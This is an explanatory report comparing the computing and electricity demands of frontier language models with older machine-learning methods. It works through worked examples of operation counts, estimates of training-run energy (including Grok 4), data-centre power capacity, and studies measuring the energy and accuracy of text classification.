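# Energy and Computing Demands of Frontier AI Compared with Older Machine Learning: Are They an Obstacle to Its Benefits?

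## What is being compared, and what would count as an obstacle?

In machine learning, a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For decades, the standard methods were small models, such as logistic regression, decision trees and modest neural networks, that each did one job and mostly ran on ordinary computers. A large language model (LLM) is a much larger neural network, with roughly a billion or more adjustable numbers. Its developer trains it to continue text, and people then use it for many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. They run on specialised chips in large data centres and need far more chips, floor space and electricity than the older methods do.

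"Older" refers to when the methods appeared, and people still use them every day. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) points out that systems for forecasting weather or categorising photos are AI too, although most people now use "AI" to mean LLMs.

### One job, two methods

Suppose a town council receives 10,000 letters a year and wants to sort them into ten topics, such as roads, schools and housing.

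To use logistic regression, the staff first label 500 letters by hand. The program takes the 5,000 most common words and keeps one number, a weight, for each pairing of a word with a topic. These 50,000 weights are the model's parameters. To sort a new letter, the program adds up the weights of the letter's words for each topic, turns the ten sums into probabilities and picks the most probable topic. Training finds good weights. The program sorts the 500 labelled letters, compares its answers with the staff's, shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. Using the finished weights to sort a new letter is called inference.

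An LLM can sort the letters without being given labelled examples, which is called zero-shot use. The staff write an instruction that lists the ten topics, add the letter, and get back a topic name. The model's developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text, which software splits into tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word.

The two methods also require different human work. *Green MLOps to Green GenOps* (Sánchez-Mompó, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) describes the older sequence as preparing data, experimenting, training and then inference. A team that uses a generative model usually starts with one that someone else has trained, and spends its time writing and testing instructions. If the council adds an eleventh topic, it has to label new examples and retrain the logistic regression model, whereas with the LLM it only has to add the topic to the instructions.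 The LLM's extra computation can therefore save the council work even where both methods sort equally well.

### Counting the arithmetic

The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nearly all of the arithmetic in an LLM consists of multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the products. Each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition for every token, which gives a working rule for inference:

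operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Training costs three times as much per token. The computer runs the text forward through the network, at 2 operations per parameter, and then works backwards from the error. At each layer it has to calculate how the error would change with the weights, in order to correct them, and how it would change with the layer's inputs, in order to carry on to the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward run, as the technical report *CWM* (2025) sets out in its derivation. Hence:

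operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) already used both rules. They apply to dense transformers, where the transformer is the network design behind today's LLMs and "dense" means that the model uses every parameter to process every token.

If a letter and its instruction come to 500 tokens, sorting it with a small dense LLM of 8 billion parameters takes 2 × 8 billion × 500, or 8 trillion operations (8 × 10¹²), ignoring the few tokens of the answer. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10²³ operations.

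The same counting works for logistic regression. A letter with 200 different words involves 200 × 10 = 2,000 weights, so sorting it takes about 4,000 operations. Training needs only 4 operations per weight, because there is no earlier layer to carry the error back to. A hundred passes over 500 such letters take 400 million operations, or roughly a second on an ordinary processor.

Both rules leave out attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention requires more computation per token as the text gets longer, though this hardly matters for a text as short as a letter. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide written at Google DeepMind, calculates that attention dominates training computation only when the text is longer than eight times the model's internal width, or about 64,000 tokens for a large model.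 *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, checked the training rule against a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6% less than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. Only these active parameters count in the two rules. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for a given token. Its initial training covered 33 trillion tokens, so the training rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters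 would give a figure 33 times too high. The mistake could have legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

*Tying the Loop* (2026) notes that all the inactive parameters must still sit in memory, because the next token may use a different set. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore need little arithmetic but still require a lot of hardware.

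A model is trained once, while inference recurs with every use. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) therefore writes a system's lifetime energy as the training energy plus the energy of all inference, and defines a crossover point at which the two are equal. Counted in operations, training takes 6 per parameter per token and inference takes 2, so a dense model reaches the crossover after processing three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the small LLM above, that is 45 trillion tokens, or 90 billion letters. The council's 10,000 letters would be assigned a negligible share of the training energy, but only because so many other people use the same model.

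### From operations to electricity

A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used by drawing one watt for an hour. A ten-watt bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour and 240 Wh in a day. Power stations and grid connections have limits in watts, usually given in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). Electricity bills and emissions depend mostly on watt-hours.

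Converting operations to watt-hours requires knowing the hardware's speed and power draw. LLMs run on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that are built to do many multiplications in parallel. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, at close to 10¹⁵ operations per second in a common number format. Real training runs typically reach 20% to 60% of the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another.

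If the council's accelerator achieved 40% of that peak and drew 1,000 watts, including its share of the server around it, each letter would take a fiftieth of a second. The year's 10,000 letters would take 200 seconds and use about 56 Wh. Handling letters one at a time would be less efficient because part of the chip would be unused.

The building also uses electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so the lowest possible value is 1.0. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* gives the example of a PUE of 1.2, at which each kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, fans, pumps and losses in power distribution. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 across the facilities in its survey, or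 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight. New sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. At a PUE of 1.36, the council's letters use 76 Wh.

That figure depends on what the estimate includes, which is called its system boundary. If the accelerator accounts for 700 of the 1,000 watts, an estimate for the chip alone comes to 39 Wh, about half the figure for the whole building, though both rest on the same physical facts. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts the active accelerators, the processors and memory that support them, idle machines kept in reserve, and the building's overhead. It leaves out external networks, users' own devices and training. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, also records whether a source counts hardware manufacturing.

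An energy estimate also depends on which work is counted. A commercial service may pass each request through additional models that route it or check it for safety, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) warns that an estimate covering only the main model's call will be too low. Two energy figures for "one query" are comparable only if they cover the same task and use the same hardware boundary.

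### Ratio, absolute amount and total

In the council's case, the LLM performs 8 trillion operations per letter and logistic regression performs 4,000, a ratio of two billion to one. The energy ratio is smaller because an ordinary computer uses electricity to load programs and move data however little arithmetic it does, and because accelerators use far less energy per operation. Even so, *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) reports that the energy used for a single sorting task varied between models by a factor of more than a million.

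Although the ratio is large, the absolute amount is only 76 Wh for a year's letters, enough to run a ten-watt bulb for one working day. At 16.8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the default price in Bahi's calculator, that electricity costs little more than a cent. An hour of a clerk's time spent on labelling would cost more than the council saved on electricity by avoiding the LLM.

It is also a mistake to consider only the small amount of energy per use. Bahi gives a conversion for large populations in which a billion people each using E watt-hours a day draw an average of E ÷ 24 gigawatts. One watt-hour each per day comes to about 42 megawatts. At 24 Wh each, still less than three hours of the ten-watt bulb, the draw is a gigawatt, about the output of a large power reactor, and the yearly consumption is nearly 9 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). No individual user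 would notice the difference on a bill, but the company supplying them all would have to find a power station's worth of electricity.

### Three meanings of "obstacle"

Ostrovsky begins with three people who worry about AI and energy: a homeowner who blames AI for a higher electricity bill, a city-dweller concerned about the climate, and an AI company that fears losing a race with China for lack of power. Plentiful electricity would address the company's worry, but the other two would remain and might well get worse. Another complaint, which none of the three makes, is that only a few rich organisations can afford the technology. "Obstacle" can thus mean a limit on supply, a barrier to access, or a harm that outweighs the benefit, and each needs different evidence.

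A supply limit exists if the world cannot provide enough chips and power for the AI that people want and would pay for. One can test for this by comparing how fast demand grows, in gigawatts and accelerators per year, with how fast manufacturers make chips and utilities connect new sites. Finished buildings waiting for power and companies rationing their services would also be evidence. High consumption alone would not, since an industry can use a lot of electricity without running short of it. The length of a shortage also matters, because a queue of several years for a grid connection delays benefits, while a lasting limit would prevent them.

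An access barrier affects particular people and institutions, and it can exist even when overall supply is ample. It depends on how the cost of what someone wants to do compares with their budget. The council could not afford to train a frontier model. Whether it could run a downloaded one on its own machines would depend mainly on whether it could afford enough memory to hold the parameters. Paying a provider to process 5 million tokens a year would cost much less. Evidence that almost nobody can build these models therefore does little to show that people cannot use them.

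The claim of net harm is the hardest to settle because it requires weighing the harms against the benefits. Assessing the harms means counting the total electricity used, how utilities generate it, and the effects on climate, water, air and power bills. Only benefits beyond what older methods provide should count. If logistic regression sorts the letters just as well, the LLM's only additional benefit is some saved labour, but the older method's low electricity use is irrelevant to a job that only a frontier model can do. People who live beside a data centre's gas turbines breathe the exhaust, while most users live elsewhere, so a neighbourhood can be worse off even if the benefits outweigh the harms overall.

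Easing one obstacle can make another worse. A power shortage holds down emissions, but a company that gets around the shortage by installing gas turbines adds to them. Cheaper inference lets more people use a model, which may raise total energy consumption even as each answer takes less energy.

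## What hardware and power does it take to train a frontier model, and an older one?

Training a small model on a laptop can take less than a watt-hour of electricity. Training Grok 4, a frontier model that Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh, billions of watt-hours), roughly a trillion times as much.

### From a laptop to 100,000 chips

Gradient boosting is still a standard method for data in tables. The program builds a small decision tree that makes a rough prediction, fits a second tree to the remaining errors, and repeats this for several hundred trees. Suppose a bank wants to predict defaults from 100,000 past loans, with 50 facts about each, and builds 500 trees of six levels. At every level the program reads every fact about every loan and updates two running sums, which comes to 500 × 6 × 100,000 × 50 × 2, or 3 × 10¹⁰ additions. A laptop that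 does a billion of these per second finishes in 30 seconds. At 40 watts, it uses a third of a watt-hour.

The next three models are historical examples that nobody would train the same way now. AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned many researchers towards neural networks. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Processing a photograph took about 0.72 billion multiplications and as many additions, and training on it took three times that. The network went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, so training took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in total. If the whole computer drew 700 watts, the training used about 90 kWh, or three days' electricity for an average American home.

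BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, could be adapted to jobs such as sorting text and finding answers in a document. Google trained the larger version for four days on 64 of its own accelerators, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations and drew 34 kilowatts of power, which comes to about 3.3 megawatt-hours (MWh) over the four days.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the training rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the run used 10,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for 14.8 days at 330 watts each. Adding a tenth for the building's own power use gives a total of 1,287 MWh, or an average draw of 3.6 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates a draw of 4.8 megawatts,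 a third higher.

| Model | Operations | Hardware | Time | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees (in use today) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | One laptop | 30 seconds | 0.3 Wh |
| AlexNet, 2012 (history) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2 gaming GPUs | 5–6 days | about 90 kWh |
| BERT-Large, 2018 (history) | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 64 TPUs | 4 days | about 3.3 MWh |
| GPT-3, 2020 (history) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10,000 V100 GPUs | 15 days | about 1,290 MWh |
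| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 100,000 H100 equivalents | about 100 days | about 310 GWh |

Training Grok 4 took about a billion times as many operations as training AlexNet, but about 3.4 million times as much electricity, because better hardware performed some 300 times as many operations per watt-hour by 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, Grok 4's chips could repeat all of GPT-3's training in a little over two hours.

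### Working out the frontier figure

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. But most developers publish little about their training, and Epoch AI marks its own estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, as speculative. The leading models of 2026 may well have taken more computation than Grok 4.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for H100-generation chips. At that speed, a single chip would need about 140 million hours to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of the peak, it would need 351 million hours.

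Epoch AI starts instead from what xAI disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how far the company scaled up. Its result is 246 million H100-hours. It then works out the power for each chip:

- An H100 draws at most 700 watts.
- Multiplying by 2.03 adds the other hardware, such as processors and network switches.
- Multiplying by 1.2 adds cooling and losses in the building.
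- Multiplying by three quarters allows for chips drawing less than their maximum on average.

The product is 1,279 watts. Running at that power for 246 million hours uses 315 GWh (Epoch AI gives 310), and running for 351 million hours would use about 450 GWh.

The operation count and the chip-hours agree only if the chips averaged 57% of their peak speed. That is near the top of the 20–60% range that Erben and colleagues give for real runs, and it looks high for this run. xAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts is inference, which keeps chips less busy, and Denain and Wu assume only 5–20% of peak speed for this stage. The chips may have used a more compact number format, in which they run faster, or one of the two estimates may be off. Epoch AI warns that xAI's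 public statements are often vague. The 310 GWh estimate is best read as a few hundred GWh.

Grok 4's training used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The training took 246 million chip-hours, which works out to 102 days on that many chips, at an average draw of about 126 megawatts.

Ostrovsky's guide compares the run with a year's energy for "a town of 4,000 Americans". This counts all energy, including petrol, heating fuel and industry. Epoch AI divided total US consumption, 94 × 10¹⁵ British thermal units, by 340 million people, which gives about 81,000 kWh each. That total includes heat that power stations lose when generating electricity, whereas the run's 310 GWh is electricity already generated. Americans use roughly 12,000 kWh of electricity per head a year, counting homes, offices and factories, so the run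 used as much electricity as a town of about 26,000 people uses in a year. At the 29 kWh a day that Ostrovsky gives for an average household, it used as much as 29,000 homes do in a year.

This is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the electricity the United States uses in a year. Electricity accounts for only $25 million to $62 million of the estimated $490 million cost, at the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes. The difficulty for xAI was supplying 126 megawatts to one site for more than three months.

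### The computing that comes before the final run

The 310 GWh covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Before that, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic training data, and trains models that it never releases. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company wants to be sure its method is right before it spends heavily on a long run.

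Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research computing bills when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the operations used to train each company's released models, converted them into chip-hours and dollars, and compared the result with the bill. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6% of a research computing budget of about $5 billion. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without that model family, the figure is 12.2%.

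If xAI's spending followed the same pattern, the research for Grok 4, including the final run, would have used between 1.4 and 3.2 terawatt-hours. That is probably too high, because the percentages measure spending rather than energy. During experimental work, chips sit idle between jobs and after failures, and an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power. Still, a figure for the final run alone leaves out most of the resources used to develop a frontier model.

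Older methods need experiments too. The bank might try 200 settings for its trees and test each on five different splits of the data. These 1,000 trainings would take the laptop about eight hours and use a third of a kilowatt-hour.

### The "five cars" figure

One of the best-known numbers about AI and energy came from mistaking a search over many model designs for a single training run. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the emissions from training several language models, including 192 pounds of carbon dioxide for a large transformer. It also estimated the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which researchers at Google had a program try many variations on the transformer's design.

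Google's paper on the search reported 979 million training steps and a base model that needed ten hours on a TPU for 300,000 steps. Strubell and colleagues scaled this up to the full search and converted it to GPUs, getting 274,120 hours on an eight-GPU machine. They calculated that this would use 656 MWh and emit 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five average American cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. News reports then attributed these emissions to training one AI model. The mistake was easy to make because the Strubell paper listed the search among the emissions from training a single model.

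Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, had access to the company's records, and one of them, David So, had led the search. They found that the search had used 7.5 MWh and caused 3.2 tonnes of emissions, while the 2019 estimate implied 284 tonnes, 88 times as much. The program had tested its designs on a much smaller stand-in model, while Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size ones, which accounted for a factor of 18.7. The remaining factor of nearly five arose because Google's chips and data centres were more efficient than the average ones in the estimate. Training a medium-sized version of the design that the search found emitted about 2.4 kilograms, some 120,000 times less than the five cars.

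The correction is convincing on the search, because Google had the records and outsiders had to guess. It does not affect the other main finding of Strubell and colleagues, which came from the logs of a language-analysis model that one of them had developed. Training that model once took 120 GPU-hours, while the whole project took 4,789 training jobs and 239,942 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times as much. The final run was therefore an even smaller share of the total computing than at OpenAI.

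Grok 4's final training run used more than 400 times as much energy as the exaggerated 2019 figure of 656 MWh, so neither side's number is a guide to frontier training now.

### What the buildings are like

Unlike the bank's model, a frontier run needs a building designed around it, because the chips constantly exchange data and have to sit close together to do so quickly. In a conventional data centre, a rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Epoch AI describes an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs that uses more than 100 kilowatts and is just over two metres tall, with a footprint of about half a square metre. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2026 that the power density of AI servers had risen elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. It expects another fourfold rise by 2027, when one rack could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

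Almost all of this power turns into heat, and fans and air conditioning cannot carry it away fast enough. Newer sites pump a liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a separate water circuit, which carries it out of the computer rooms to chillers or cooling towers that release it outdoors.

Epoch AI estimates that at a site running at its peak with recent Nvidia systems, the rest of the server multiplies the GPUs' power use by 1.53, other computing equipment by a further 1.14, and the building by a further 1.4. The site therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which receive only about 40% of the electricity. The two overhead factors in the Grok 4 estimate, 2.03 and 1.2, also multiply to 2.44.

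Training also makes the power load uneven. Thousands of GPUs process different pieces of text at the same time, then have to combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next step. Power draw drops while they wait and jumps back when computation resumes. According to the IEA, AI data centres see repeated swings of more than half their rated server load within a second. At a site with 100 megawatts of servers, that is a swing of more than 50 megawatts. In a conventional data centre, many unrelated jobs start and stop at different moments, which smooths the total load.

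Power stations cannot follow such rapid changes in demand, so operators are installing batteries to absorb them. The IEA thinks data centres worldwide could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. The swings mean a site needs more equipment, but they do not seem to prevent it from running.

### The largest sites and how fast they grow

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its operating capacity at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

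Epoch AI derives these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures for the three sites differ by less than that, so their order is uncertain. They also exclude cooling. To include it, Epoch AI by default multiplies the figures by 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, which would put Colossus 2 ahead, at about 1,320 megawatts against 1,240. All of these numbers are for the power a site can draw, and actual consumption may be lower.

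Colossus 2 leads in computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In early November, Epoch AI estimated that the largest site had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Grok 4's training used 246 million chip-hours, which would take about a week if developers could spread the work evenly over that many chips. Owners usually run other work on sites this large too, and can divide them among several training runs and the everyday use of finished models.

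Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The power that a training run draws has grown more slowly, roughly doubling each year. Longer runs and more efficient hardware account for most of the difference. Epoch AI finds that runs have grown in length by a factor of about 1.4 each year, and its *AI energy use* reports that hardware has become about 40% more efficient each year. Together with the growth in power, these trends explain a 3.9-fold yearly increase in computation (2 × 1.4 × 1.4). The remainder may come from busier chips and more compact number formats, or from error in the estimates.

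On these trends, the electricity used per training run grows about 2.8-fold a year. This fits fairly well with the increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which was 240-fold in about five years, or nearly threefold a year.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate. Technology improves so quickly that a developer planning a very long run would do better to wait and start with newer chips and training methods. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. After that, developers will have to accept slower growth in computation or add chips faster, which would increase power draw.

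Single sites are growing even faster than training runs. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year), and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven (3.3-fold a year). The ratio between the annual rates is again about 1.4, in line with the improvement in hardware.

If the power drawn by the largest training run doubles every year from Grok 4's 126 megawatts in 2025, it will reach about 4 gigawatts in 2030. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest single runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by then. The biggest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts of power for computing in 2028, and the largest US power station can generate about 7 gigawatts. A run near the top of the forecast would therefore need several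 power stations. Ostrovsky expects companies to link data centres in different places with fibre-optic cable and train one model across all of them.

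## On a task that both can do, how much more energy does a large language model use?

When an LLM and an older model sort the same texts into categories, the LLM typically uses hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity. The exact ratio depends on the models compared and is hard to measure because the older model may finish in a second or two. Either kind of model can be more accurate.

### Sorting comments on a nuclear waste site

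*Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, by Johannes Zschache and Tilman Hartwig of the German Environment Agency, tests models on a task much like the one with the council's letters. The models had to identify the topic of public comments about areas where Germany might store high-level radioactive waste. Zschache and Hartwig used the 378 published comments whose topic came up at least ten times, which left 14 topics. They trained the older models on half of the comments, tested every model on the other 189, and repeated this with ten random splits.

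The older models were logistic regression and XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. Both need text in the form of numbers, and the researchers tried three ways of producing them:

- counting words, as in the council example
- counting sequences of two or three characters, which copes better with long German compound words
- using a pretrained neural network of 278 million parameters to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings

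The eleven LLMs had up to 72 billion parameters and received only the comment and a list of the 14 topics. Four of them were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Everything ran on a cluster with H100 GPUs. The energy figures come from CodeCarbon, a program that reads the power draw of the GPUs and estimates that of the processor and memory. They exclude cooling, training and model loading.

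Logistic regression on embeddings was the most accurate method, getting 57% of the 189 comments right and using 0.12 Wh in total. The most accurate LLM, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, got 51% right and used 48.66 Wh, about 400 times as much. Logistic regression on plain word counts got 43% right, better than six of the eleven LLMs, and used less than 0.01 Wh.

A reasoning model that DeepSeek derived from another 70-billion-parameter Llama model used 702 Wh, 14 times as much as Llama 3.1 70B, and was slightly less accurate (46% against 48%). It used the most energy of any model in the study, in which energy use varied a million-fold.

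The topic list probably explains part of the LLMs' poor results. It included both "geoWK", an official abbreviation for a set of geological criteria, and "application of geoWK", as well as separate topics for the availability of data and the provision of data. The names alone don't show how officials distinguished these topics, but a model can partly learn this from 189 sorted comments. Even so, 57% is too low for a public office to forward comments without checking them.

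### Four other collections of text

Zschache and Hartwig then repeated the test on four public datasets, using 200 texts for training and 200 for testing in each. The tasks were to sort news articles by subject, Yelp reviews by star rating, film reviews as positive or negative, and short messages by emotion. On every dataset, at least one LLM beat the best older model, which was always logistic regression on embeddings.

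| Texts | Older model: accuracy | Older model: energy | Most accurate LLM | LLM: accuracy | LLM: energy | Extra energy per additional correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste comments (189) | 0.57 | 0.12 Wh | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.51 | 48.66 Wh | no gain |
| News (200) | 0.83 | 0.0021 Wh | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 34.15 Wh | 3.4 Wh |
| Yelp reviews (200) | 0.43 | 0.04 Wh | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.68 | 38.20 Wh | 0.8 Wh |
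| Film reviews (200) | 0.79 | 0.01 Wh | Jamba Mini 1.5 | 0.91 | 8.37 Wh | 0.35 Wh |
| Emotions (200) | 0.59 | under 0.01 Wh | DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B (reasoning) | 0.61 | 670.40 Wh | about 170 Wh |

The last column shows the extra energy used per additional text that the LLM got right. For the news articles, an accuracy of 0.88 instead of 0.83 means ten more correct out of 200, so the extra energy comes to 3.4 Wh for each of the ten.

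The gain was largest on the Yelp reviews, where a model has to judge how pleased a customer was. On the emotions dataset, the reasoning model used a great deal of energy for a small lead, and an ordinary LLM, Phi 3.5 MoE, scored within a point of it using 8.82 Wh. The smaller Qwen model scored 1% on news, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so its answers were presumably in a form the scoring program did not recognise. People who use an LLM for sorting need to check for failures like this.

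These results may overstate how well the LLMs perform. All four datasets have been on the internet for years, and Zschache and Hartwig point out that the LLMs may have been trained on them. The nuclear waste comments were probably not in the training data.

### A million news articles

At the rates in the table, Llama 3.1 70B would need about 171 kWh to sort a million news articles, as much electricity as an average American household uses in six days. Logistic regression on embeddings would need about 0.01 kWh, so the LLM would use 16,000 times as much energy. At 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $29 for the LLM and a fifth of a cent for the older model.

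For $29, the LLM would put 50,000 more articles in the right category. If each misfiled article took up a minute of an employee's time, at $30 an hour, avoiding those errors would save $25,000. A publisher with only 200 labelled articles should therefore choose the LLM, even though it uses more energy. On the nuclear waste comments, the LLM used more energy and made more mistakes, so there was no reason to choose it.

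A publisher with many more labelled articles should choose a small model instead. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) trained three small neural networks, BERT and two of its relatives, on 120,000 labelled articles from the same news dataset. They got 94% to 95% right, compared with 88% to 91% for the commercial LLMs GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the best small model beat the best LLM by about three points. In the study with 200 labels, the LLM had won by five points. The two studies used different models, but the number of labels is probably the main reason for the reversal.

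Valdes Gonzalez compared prices instead of energy. Sorting a million articles cost $6 to $10 with the small models and $276 to $1,272 with the LLMs, at January 2026 rates. An LLM provider's price also has to cover chips, staff and any profit, so these figures are a poor measure of electricity use. The comparison also favours the small models somewhat, because their cost includes only processor rental and assumes the processors are always busy. On longer film reviews, with 25,000 labels for training, the LLMs stayed ahead by less than two points and cost at least 25 times as much.

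### Is the comparison fair?

Zschache and Hartwig gave the older models labelled examples and the LLMs none. They acknowledge this, and say that in a real application they would add background on the data and the categories to the instruction. Putting a few labelled examples in the instruction can also help. In Valdes Gonzalez's tests on short sentences from film reviews, it raised GPT-4o's score by 3.5 points and Claude's by 2.6, which brought Claude level with the best small model. On news, it helped GPT-4o a little, made Claude slightly worse, and more than tripled the amount of text to process. Fine-tuning an LLM, which means training it further on labelled examples, might help more, but neither study tried it. The LLMs in both studies are well behind the current frontier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

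The energy figures for the LLMs are probably higher than a busy commercial service would need. Llama 3.1 8B took a fifth of a second per comment, ten times as long as the estimate for the council's letters, which assumed a chip that was kept busy. Qwen 2.5 7B used less than half as much energy on older V100 chips as on H100s. Both results suggest the H100s were idle much of the time.

The measurements of the older models are even less reliable. CodeCarbon records power only every 15 seconds, but logistic regression on embeddings finished all 189 nuclear waste comments in 1.6 seconds. On the news articles, CodeCarbon recorded 0.0021 Wh with logistic regression and 0.03 Wh with XGBoost, although computing the embeddings is nearly all of the work in both cases. On Yelp, it recorded more for logistic regression (0.04 Wh) than for XGBoost (0.01 Wh). Using the higher news figure lowers the ratio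 from 16,000 to about 1,100. If the LLM's energy were also overstated tenfold, the ratio would be about 110. CodeCarbon also could not read the processors' power directly and estimated it from their maximum rating. This overstates the energy of models that run on them, which by itself would make the ratio too low.

The study also leaves out training, which hardly matters for the older models. Santos, Skiarski and colleagues trained several of them on a laptop for *Green Machine Learning*, using tables of 2,100 to 4,500 rows. Logistic regression used less than 0.4 milliwatt-hours (thousandths of a watt-hour) per training run, and XGBoost less than 3. Training the LLMs and the embedding model takes much more energy, but that energy is shared among many users.

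*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023), an earlier and widely cited comparison, found much smaller gaps. It tested 88 models on ten kinds of task. Models built for text classification used an average of 2 Wh per 1,000 texts. General-purpose models averaged 26 to 104 Wh per 1,000 uses, but those averages also include answering questions and writing summaries. For classification alone, a BERT model caused 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide emissions per 1,000 texts, while two general-purpose models caused 2.66 and 4.67 grams, about 8 and 15 times as much.

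The choice of models explains much of the difference from the German results. The small models here were neural networks running on a GPU, and the largest general-purpose model had only 11 billion parameters. The figures also include the idle power of seven other GPUs in the same machine, which makes the ratio smaller because it adds a similar amount per second to every model. Luccioni and her colleagues saw no convincing case for using general-purpose models on well-defined tasks. That was reasonable for the models of 2023, but the Yelp results show that it does not hold for every such task now.

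### What the labels cost

An employee who labels two articles a minute and earns $30 an hour would take 100 minutes to label 200 articles, at a cost of $50. A 40-watt laptop would use 67 Wh in that time, as much as Llama 3.1 70B would use to sort about 400 articles, so labelling saves energy on all but the smallest jobs.

Saving money takes far longer. Fifty dollars would buy the electricity the LLM needs to sort 1.7 million articles. A customer who pays GPT-4o's price instead of an electricity bill would recover the $50 after about 185,000 articles. Labelling 120,000 articles, as many as Valdes Gonzalez used, would take 1,000 hours and cost $30,000. At GPT-4o's price, the customer would have to sort 110 million articles to recover that cost.

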